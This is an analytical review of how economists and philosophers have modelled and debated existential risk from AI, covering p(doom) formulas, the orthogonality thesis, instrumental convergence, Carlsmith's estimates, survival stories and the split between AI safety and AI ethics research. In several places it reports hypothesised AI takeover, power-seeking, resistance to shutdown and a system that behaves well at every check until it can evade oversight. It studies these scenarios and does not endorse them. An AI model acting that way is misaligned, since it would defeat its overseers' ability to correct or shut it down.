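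Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplies the share of work tasks he expects AI to take over profitably in that time, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 15%. If AI added 0.07 percentage points to growth every year forever, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's second model would be about 0.13% with γ = 2. Low productivity gains are therefore a reason for more caution, unless AI that achieves so little would also be too weak to threaten anyone, which may well be true of the systems Acemoglu has in mind. He and Todd Lensman have also shown that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology that could do irreversible damage.

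### Cowen's demand for a model

In the spring of 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, challenged people who feared extinction from AI to publish a formal model. He said he knew of none, although they had been discussing the subject seriously for about 20 years. He thought they should publish in journals, as climate scientists had, so that anyone could examine a model's assumptions.

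The challenge was fair, because anyone who builds a model has to state which assumptions produce the disaster. Suggesting that nobody had tried was less fair, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already published a formal model of misalignment and Carlsmith had published his probabilities. Jones's first paper appeared that November, but it models a choice under risk, not how an AI system would come to kill people.

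Growiec and Prettner come closer to what Cowen asked for. They start with the probability that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), and that its goals are then wrong for people (p₃). They add the possibility that its goals are right at first but that it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom), is

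p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is one half, the result is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. With values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.38%. Growiec and Prettner also describe how each failure would happen. In one case, borrowed from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the AI system stops supplying fresh water because doing so is not part of its goal. Unlike Jones, they allow extinction to come long after the takeover.

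They support the step from takeover to disaster with the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, two premises they take from philosophers with little change. Their model assumes these premises and works out what follows. They offer the four probabilities as illustrations, not predictions. The paper therefore meets Cowen's demand in form, but its equations give an economist who doubts that machines would seek power little reason to change her mind.

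### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made a different economic argument in January 2023. If investors expected transformative AI soon, they argued, long-term interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving and more borrowing, lenders can charge more. In the simplest model, the interest rate after inflation is

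r = ρ + m + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, m the yearly chance of extinction and g the growth of consumption. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected 10% growth, it would be 11%. A 2% yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth would make it 5%. Long-term rates in the United States were below 2% after inflation when the three economists wrote, and they concluded that markets expected neither boom nor doom in the coming decades.

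Extinction risk can raise interest rates in this way. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that it makes people more impatient, so a greater threat reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it. But some people might save more in response to advanced AI, for example if they expected to lose their jobs, and this would hold rates down.

Critics also replied that investors may not have thought about the question, as many had not thought about Covid-19 in January 2020. Someone better informed would find it hard to correct the price, because she couldn't collect on a bet that the world will end. She could, however, borrow and spend the money beforehand, or profit if other investors became alarmed while there was still time.

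The argument is also much weaker against moderate estimates. A 5% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.17% a year, so it would raise the interest rate by about 0.17 percentage points. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can easily hide a change that small. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points, which would be hard to miss. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors did not share the most pessimistic forecasts, but almost no evidence about whether they agreed with the median AI researcher.

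### One paper's journey through the journals

Cowen wanted people worried about AI risk to publish in journals. Growiec, an economist at the Warsaw School of Economics, tried to do so with Prettner. He says that audiences at seminars and conferences received *The Economics of p(doom)* well and raised no serious objections, but that journals then rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One of them, *Futures*, which publishes studies of the future, said that the topic was outside its scope.

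When a journal finally sent the paper out for review, the referees recommended against publishing it. One objected that the probabilities were highly subjective and had no empirical support, and the other made a similar complaint. The first also thought the definition of alignment was too abstract and the assumption that nobody could reverse an AI takeover was too absolute. Growiec answered that the probabilities had to be subjective because there are no past cases of extinction by AI. He added that the paper's main conclusion did not depend on any particular figure, since even a very small chance of extinction would usually justify more investment in safety.

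His first answer is right, but the second goes too far. Growiec and Prettner ask what a planner would pay to remove the risk entirely, and removing any real risk is worth something. Whether to fund safety research also depends on how much risk the money would remove. In Jones's model, the best budget is zero when the risk is small and the remedy is weak. The referee also raised a fair objection to the content by doubting that a takeover would be irreversible, because the claim that people could never regain control is one of the most disputed steps in the argument.

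Growiec is one disappointed author, and he chose which parts of the reports to quote. Editors reject many papers without review, and a rejection does not show whether they disliked the subject, the method or the quality of the work. Growiec suspects that the thought of extinction frightens them. He also writes in an online comment that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risk, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. An author who replied to his account had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, but only after many rejections.

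Growiec had already argued in a peer-reviewed journal that AI poses an imminent existential risk (*Existential risk from transformative AI*, 2024). He now lists the rejected paper as a 2026 article in *Economic Modelling*.

Jones had an easier time getting published. The American Economic Review: Insights, one of the profession's leading journals, published his first paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The referees' complaint about subjective probabilities would apply to him too, since he wrote that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% were "completely made up". A leading economics journal can therefore accept both the subject and invented probabilities.

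Jones was already famous, which may have helped. But he also asked a narrower question, used a formula that every macroeconomist knows, and said he was not trying to decide whether to shut AI down. Growiec and Prettner had to persuade referees about takeover, alignment and several ways humanity could die before they could get to the economics. Jones's second paper is a poorer comparison, because it appeared in an invited conference volume and did not need approval from the editors who had rejected Growiec. It would be fairer to compare how the same journals treated papers on AI extinction and equally speculative papers on other subjects by researchers of similar standing.

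## How philosophers took up and attacked the argument

Growiec's referees objected that his probabilities had no empirical support. A philosopher can publish an argument about AI without data if the premises are explicit and the conclusion follows from them. David Chalmers, a leading philosopher of mind, made an argument of this kind in *The Singularity* (2010). He noted that academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums, popular books and workshops run by an independent institute, and he guessed that its "highly speculative flavor" had put them off.

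A singularity, in Chalmers's sense, is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. His argument for it has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

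Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop developing AI. He wrote the steps out so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain is only about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns and thought they were unlikely to prevent a large increase.

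Chalmers concluded that superintelligence will arrive, which is only the first step of the AI risk argument. He discussed the danger separately, as a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, a fully rational system could value anything, whereas on Kant's view it would be moral, so an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion with it. Chalmers leaned towards Hume. He warned that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful system that valued scientific progress and was indifferent to them.

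### Twenty-six replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then gave two special issues to commentaries on the paper. According to Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the first, he and Chalmers agreed on the idea at a party after a conference on consciousness. Chalmers answered all 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), where he sorted nearly all of them by their attitude to the singularity. Counting the contributors by profession gives this table:

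| Contributors | Think it likely | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Not sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 academic philosophers | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 AI researchers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 others | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The philosophers were more cautious than the AI researchers but not very hostile. However, the numbers are tiny, and people who thought the subject worthless were unlikely to write a commentary on it.

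Numbering the premises only partly succeeded in getting critics to address them. Of the seven wholly sceptical commentaries, four did not really engage with the arguments for the premises. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, did engage with them, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each generation to improve by at least a fixed amount, so McDermott would have to deny that each generation can do so. Chalmers was right about the logic, but his reply offered no evidence that the gains would stay large.

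Fewer than half of the commentaries were mainly about whether AI or superintelligence would arrive. Six focused on consciousness or personal identity, including whether a person would survive having their mind copied onto a computer. Daniel Dennett, a well-known critic of Chalmers's views on consciousness, wrote mostly about those views. These philosophers responded to Chalmers's paper because it raised questions they already worked on, and they could discuss those questions without deciding whether AI was dangerous.

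Dennett also thought that society's dependence on the internet deserved more attention. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Nick Bostrom sided with Hume in his orthogonality thesis, published the same year as these replies. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the thesis cannot support the case for existential risk that Bostrom and others rest on it. They reduce that case to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first,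 it means general intelligence, which is like the human kind and includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. An argument that switches meanings in this way is invalid, like the inference that feathers cannot be dark because they are light.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who fear AI suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a system that can reason about its power supply should also be able to reason about its own goal.

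The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had commented on a draft of Müller and Cannon's paper, replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent system could think about its goal. But suppose a machine that wants only paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping its present goal will nearly always produce more. Häggström's exception is a machine in the power of a stronger AI, which threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the new goal, and promises it a huge number of paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, since all this reasoning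 serves a goal.

The philosopher Leonard Dung made the related point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that a superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to act on them.

Häggström and Dung are right to reject Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument is invalid. The orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal, and the ability to reconsider a goal does not rule that out. Müller and Cannon would need to show that reconsidering a goal must lead to a better one.

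But Häggström's argument depends partly on how he defines a final goal. A biologist asked him why such a clever machine could not see that paperclips are a poor thing to live for. He answered that a machine that switched for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This protects the thesis but leaves open how many real systems would have goals that rigid. People seem to revise even their deepest aims. Dung suggests that human final goals may instead be basic drives such as hunger, which nobody revises, though a hunger striker comes close to doing so. He also argues that in reinforcement learning the reward seems to determine a system's goal, whatever its abilities. The agent that ignored the coin and went to where the coin used to be shows that the link between reward and goal is looser than he claims.

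Dung also considers an argument that a superintelligence would be good, which many philosophers might find tempting. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it, a view called internalism. A superintelligence would then want to do what is right. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% towards internalism, so between 6% and 41% must hold both views. Dung thinks that people who hold the first are less likely to hold the second.

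He replies that internalism concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and goes on turning people into paperclips, an internalist will say that it never made the judgement sincerely. He adds that this "is not comforting".

This reply does not answer a more modest objection. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, the most capable systems might usually turn out decent. The orthogonality thesis would still be true, because a malign superintelligence would remain possible, but the risk would be much smaller. Settling the question would require evidence about how real systems learn.

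Müller and Cannon do not claim that AI is safe. They think a system with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, admit that they may have made a mistake, and say that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### From useful means to power

Instrumental convergence has attracted a different kind of criticism. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. Suppose one choice leads to a single outcome and another keeps three others open. If an agent ranks the four at random, its favorite will be one of those three in 75% of cases, so it will usually keep its options open.

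Gallow found this tendency, along with tendencies to leave less to chance and to preserve one's present desires. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve oneself, and he concluded that instrumental rationality at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. This is a more precise version of the doubt about whether many agents would pursue something just because it would help them. His analysis is limited, though, because developers don't choose goals at random, and the goals that training favours could make power more or less attractive than random goals would.

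### Would machines improve themselves quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) attacks the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on assumptions about growth without adequately supporting them. He objects that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow stage can hold up the rest, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

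In Bostrom's model, the speed of improvement is the effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", his term for how hard the next improvement is. Suppose that a system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its level of intelligence. It starts at level 1 and at first improves at a rate of one level every 18 months. What happens next depends entirely on recalcitrance:

| As the system improves, the next gain becomes | Level after one year | Level after five years |
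|---|---|---|
| harder in proportion to its level | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| neither harder nor easier | 1.9 | 28 |
| easier in proportion to its level | 3 | infinite, after 18 months |

Bostrom describes a case like the one in the last row. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he supports it with an 18-month doubling time taken from past improvements in hardware and software. Thorstad replies that hardware improved that fast but intelligence did not, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

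This is a strong reply to Bostrom's use of the trend. It is weaker as a forecast, because the trends come mostly from a period when people did the research, and human researchers can't be copied. A large enough increase in effort can make up for harder problems. *Rebooting the singularity*, which its author also shared with the forum, defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics with theoretical and empirical arguments.

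The AI risk argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so it could still hold if Thorstad is right. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities, in charge of much of the economy and of weapons, could be dangerous simply because there are so many of them. Slow improvement mainly affects the argument's last step, by giving people longer to notice and correct a problem.

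### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith's version, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, does not require an explosion either. His 2021 estimate of about 5% came from these conditional probabilities:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act very capably | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
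| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone has lost power permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Machine learning researchers disliked Carlsmith's talk on this argument, but its format suited reviewers, who could dispute one number at a time. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of reviews, which Carlsmith published. Among the philosophers, Christian Tarsney put the overall risk at about 3.5%, David Wallace at about 2% and Thorstad at 0.00002%. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, put it above 77%. The highest figure is nearly four million times the lowest, and since all four reviewers had read the same text, its wording can't explain the gap.

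Soares also objected that the method can make almost anything look unlikely if the list of steps is long enough, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, the chance is 0.5⁶, or about 2%. But a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown he is stronger than he looked, so his odds at the fourth should rise. People often forget to make this adjustment. A list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

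Multiplying probabilities can also make the final estimate too high. Suppose a sceptic privately gives each of six premises a 10% chance, but writes 30% because she feels 10% looks closed-minded. Her answer rises from one in a million to about one in 1,400. Omitting a doubtful premise also raises the estimate, because the calculation treats a missing premise as certain.

The method is worth keeping despite both problems. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which is the right protection against Silver's mistake if people imagine the earlier premises coming true before they answer. Someone who guesses a single overall figure is still answering the same questions, but without having them spelled out.

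### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round and ask how humanity might survive. For humanity to perish, all four of their "survival stories" must fail: a scientific barrier, a ban, harmless goals and reliable oversight. If each fails with a probability of 0.5, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each fails with a probability of 0.9, it is about 66%. The paper also includes less uniform cases:

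| | Barrier works | Ban works | Goals are safe | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Each probability in the calculation is conditional on the failure of the stories before it, so the four stories need not be independent. A reader who can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist might give each an even chance of being right. If she averages their figures for each story, she gets 50% every time and a risk of 6%. But if the first story fails, she has good evidence that the pessimist is right. Her probability that the second story also fails should then rise to 82%, the third to 89% and the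 fourth to 90%. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 gives a risk of about 33% instead of 6%, which matches the average of the optimist's and the pessimist's final answers.

Cappelen and colleagues regard the strong optimist's confidence as unreasonable, because each story faces a serious difficulty. A ban would have to hold in every country, although each has a reason to race ahead. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because even a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to 63% over a thousand years. If safety improved enough to halve the yearly risk every century, the total would be only about 18%, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to repeatedly overcome old safeguards.

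These long periods make the results hard to compare with other estimates, such as Carlsmith's 5%, which covered the years up to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues also define survival differently. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, but not a future in which AI systems hold political control and leave people considerable personal freedom.

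They say openly that asking about survival puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. This is close to a pure change of framing, since denying a premise of the argument for doom produces a survival story. A perfectly consistent reader would give the same answer either way, but real readers may not, and the change could even backfire. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an outcome more probable when it is broken down into separate ways it could happen, so a reader who sees four ways to survive may become more hopeful. Nobody seems to have tested this with philosophers.

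One practical conclusion that Cappelen and colleagues draw is uncomfortable for safety researchers. Preventing a serious accident could remove the best chance of a ban on further development, because an accident might persuade governments to impose one. Cappelen and colleagues do not claim that people should let accidents happen, but they recommend preparing to use an accident or a near miss to win support for a ban.

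### Longtermism and the forums

Much of this debate developed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. This connection has made some readers suspicious. Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence grew out of a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, including effective altruism and longtermism. Thorstad finds similar weaknesses across longtermist arguments. In the podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argues for concentrating on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

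The AI risk argument does not depend on longtermism. None of Carlsmith's first five premises concerns the value of future generations, and a catastrophe before 2070 would kill or disempower many people now alive. Longtermism matters when someone infers that AI risk deserves more money than malaria. Doubts about an argument's origins don't show that a premise is false, though they are a fair reason to ask who funded the work and which critics the funders left out.

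No one knows how many philosophers the association has put off. The association is a poor explanation for Thorstad's scepticism, since he used to work at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, a centre of academic longtermism, and knows the literature well.

Publication on forums may be another obstacle, because a philosopher looking for something to cite may not search there. But ideas now move both ways between forums and journals. After *Ratio* published Müller and Cannon's paper, one of the two presented it on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, in a post titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and invited readers to find mistakes.

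### Into the journals

Philosophy journals have published both sides. Müller and Cannon thank reviewers for *Analysis* as well as *Ratio*, which suggests that they submitted their paper to *Analysis* first. In 2024 *Analysis* published Dung's reply to them. *Philosophical Studies* published Thorstad's attack on the singularity and also ran a special issue on AI safety. One of the issue's two guest editors, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, which had also funded fellowships for philosophers. The special issue is therefore weaker evidence that philosophers' interests changed spontaneously than the same number of unsolicited papers would be.

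Some of the new work draws a technical puzzle from the argument. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), also in *Philosophical Studies*, asks decision theorists what preferences would make an agent useful but unwilling to resist being switched off. A philosopher can work on that question and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Torben Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three of the sceptics' objections. They observe that these objections were common in the press but had received little careful attention from academics. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, the second is that the real danger lies in human weakness rather than in AI, and the third is that people will have many opportunities to intervene before a catastrophe.

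The first of these restates Dennett's complaint, and Chalmers's answer is still somewhat persuasive. Whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms is a factual question, and the extinction risk could be real even if it does. The objection about opportunities to intervene is the most damaging of the three if it is true, because it denies the argument's last step. But counting the opportunities is not enough to support it, because they may fail together, as the survival stories may. For example, a system could behave well at every check until it no longer has to.

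In 2025 Oxford University Press published a shortened version of Carlsmith's report in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*. One of the three editors was Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%.

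## Who writes with whom and who cites whom

People who write a paper together usually have to agree on more than an editor and a contributor do, if only on which problem deserves their time. Thorstad, for example, published Carlsmith's argument as an editor even though he rejects it. No study seems to have mapped who writes about AI risk with whom across economics, computer science and philosophy. The best data concern the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which is mostly within computer science. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, while AI ethics researchers study bias, unfair treatment and other harms that AI systems already cause.

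Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. Roytburg and Miller kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

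Roytburg and Miller labelled each paper by its keywords alone. The collection has 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 "mixed" papers with both. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers together, and linked any two people who had written together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, so the network has 4,564 authors.

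Homophily is the share of links that join two people from the same group. If 100 safety researchers and 100 ethics researchers chose their co-authors at random, homophily would be about 50%. It would be 100% if nobody wrote with the other group. Roytburg and Miller measured 83.1%. Their figures imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the two groups. They also report that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups.

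### What the labels build in

Of the 4,564 authors, 51% are mixed, more than the pure safety and pure ethics authors combined, which is hard to reconcile with two closed camps. If authors had picked their papers at random from the whole collection, 59% of those with two papers would be mixed, and a larger share of those with three or four. So authors do specialise, but not very strongly by this measure.

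To get 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller must have counted at least some mixed authors as safety or ethics researchers, but they don't explain how. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the paper would contain at least one keyword, and that keyword would make one of them mixed. Yet about one link in six crosses between the camps. Their claim that four in five collaborations are between people who focus exclusively on one side doesn't fit their own definitions.

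The method also creates some homophily by itself, because co-authors share a paper and therefore its keywords. In a hypothetical field where no one prefers either side, every paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics. Each author has two papers and is assigned to the camp that matches the majority of them, and a coin toss settles ties. Two people who share a safety paper then each have a 75% chance of being assigned to the safety camp, and the probability that they are assigned to the same camp is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Teams that publish together repeatedly would push the figure higher.

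Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling authors' labels, which removes this effect from the comparison. A fairer test would shuffle papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so anyone could run this test. The divide would probably remain, since 83% is well above 62.5%, but it would look smaller.

Part of the measured divide may also come from differences in wording. The safety list includes "scalable oversight" and "loss of control", while the ethics list includes "meaningful human control" and "human-in-the-loop". Two papers on how people can stay in control of a machine could therefore be assigned to opposite camps because they use different terms. The language model that screened the papers also classified each one by field, so using those classifications as labels would be an easy check.

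The claim about 5% of papers is based on a table that counts authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of safety and ethics researchers, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the top 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few very well-connected people link almost any two groups in this network, and only the difference of 1.7 percentage points has to do with safety and ethics.

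Roytburg and Miller also removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero. They take this as a sign that the connection between the fields is fragile. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, presumably all among the 100 removed, and the share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

Their better evidence is the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of at most five steps. Such chains connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. That gap is real, but the chains connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, against 23.6% within safety. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers, so ethics looks more like a scattered field than a closed group.

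An ethics researcher may read and cite safety papers every week without writing one. The data cover the twelve conferences but not the journals in which economists and philosophers publish, so they contain nothing about how people like Jones or Thorstad fit in.

### Present harms and future ones

Suppose that software for ranking job applicants keeps placing women too low. A safety researcher would tend to look for a faulty objective, such as a reward for imitating past hiring decisions. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask who chose that objective, whom the mistakes harm and whether software should rank people at all.

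Roytburg and Miller suggest that two complaints lie behind the divide. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, an objection Swoboda and colleagues also examined. Critics say that concern about an improbable future catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from the harm that existing systems do, especially to people from marginalised groups, and so delays justice for those harmed.

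Safety researchers can reply that even a small chance of extinction justifies some work, as Chalmers told Dennett. They can also deny that work on extinction risk competes with work on bias. The same methods for examining the inside of a model might reveal a hidden goal or show why the model ranks women too low. Concern about AI could also increase total funding instead of moving money from one problem to the other.

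Paper counts give this reply some support. Safety and ethics papers are almost equally common in Roytburg and Miller's collection, and the yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so safety has not visibly crowded ethics out of these conferences. But ethics might have grown faster without safety, and the critics worry at least as much about funding and public attention, which paper counts don't measure.

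The distraction charge is about priorities, so a researcher could make it and still accept all four steps of the AI risk argument.

The complaint in the other direction is that ethics research is hard to turn into engineering. A paper may call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what anyone should change in a model or its training. The complaint is fair for some papers, but ethics researchers also publish measures of fairness and methods for auditing software and using less personal data. Some of their recommendations, such as a ban on facial recognition, are meant for legislatures rather than engineers.

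Roytburg and Miller's data can't show whether these disputes keep the two groups apart. Co-authors often share an employer or a supervisor, and separate conferences, funders and university departments could produce the same pattern without any hostility.

### The same topics for different reasons

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what the two groups study. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of AI companies, institutes and individual researchers. They labelled papers by source rather than by keywords, so a safety paper presented at an ethics conference counts as ethics. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three topics.

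Some topics belong almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Only safety researchers were working on ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. But the two groups also share several topics, usually with different aims:

| Shared topic | Usual concern in ethics papers | Usual concern in safety papers |
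|---|---|---|
| Explaining how a system decides | Holding someone accountable when it fails | Preventing it from failing |
| Benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Robustness, misuse and loss of control |
| Training data | Transparency, copyright and abusive content | What the system memorises and how well it generalises |
| Data that change over time | Whether the system stays fair | Whether it still performs well |

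Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how similar the two literatures were each year, using software that turns each abstract into a list of numbers. They found that the similarity has grown, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper, but they warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

They describe the divide as a struggle over scarce attention and funding, and identify four responses to it. Some people try to discredit the other side, some avoid the subject, and some attend the same conference but talk past each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the fourth, stating the disagreements openly and working together on shared problems. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) goes further and calls the division into two camps false.

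### Safety research without the AI risk argument

Growth in the number of safety papers does not necessarily mean that more computer scientists accept the AI risk argument. For their review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and selected 383 papers on AI safety, which they sorted by type of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier when some of the data is mislabeled. The smallest group, on "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

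Some of this breadth comes from the search terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in ordinary machine learning. They also left out forums and most unpublished papers, where much of the work on existential risk appears. A different definition of AI safety would have changed which papers they counted. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is safety research. On that view, a study of biased hiring software belongs to AI safety, and Roytburg and Miller measured a divide within one field.

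Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that presenting AI safety as a matter of existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general. All three claims are plausible, but they can't be tested by reviewing published papers. Researchers could easily test the last one by randomly assigning people to hear that the same safety rule is meant to prevent either extinction or ordinary accidents, then comparing how much each group supports it.

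### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Conference papers give a poor picture of how people worried about existential risk exchange ideas. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe these people as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace the community's ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

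Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the forums in her spare time. A network of conference papers might not include her, even if the argument had determined her career. Ahmed and colleagues also point to money. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of the community's organisations and projects before his company went bankrupt.

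Their paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose editors were openly critical of the industry, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. A critical account can still be accurate, and this one helps in judging how much weight to give agreement within the community. If a forecaster, a researcher and a prize judge all learned the argument from the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their opinions separately. Agreement among sceptics who trained in one department is weaker evidence for the same reason.

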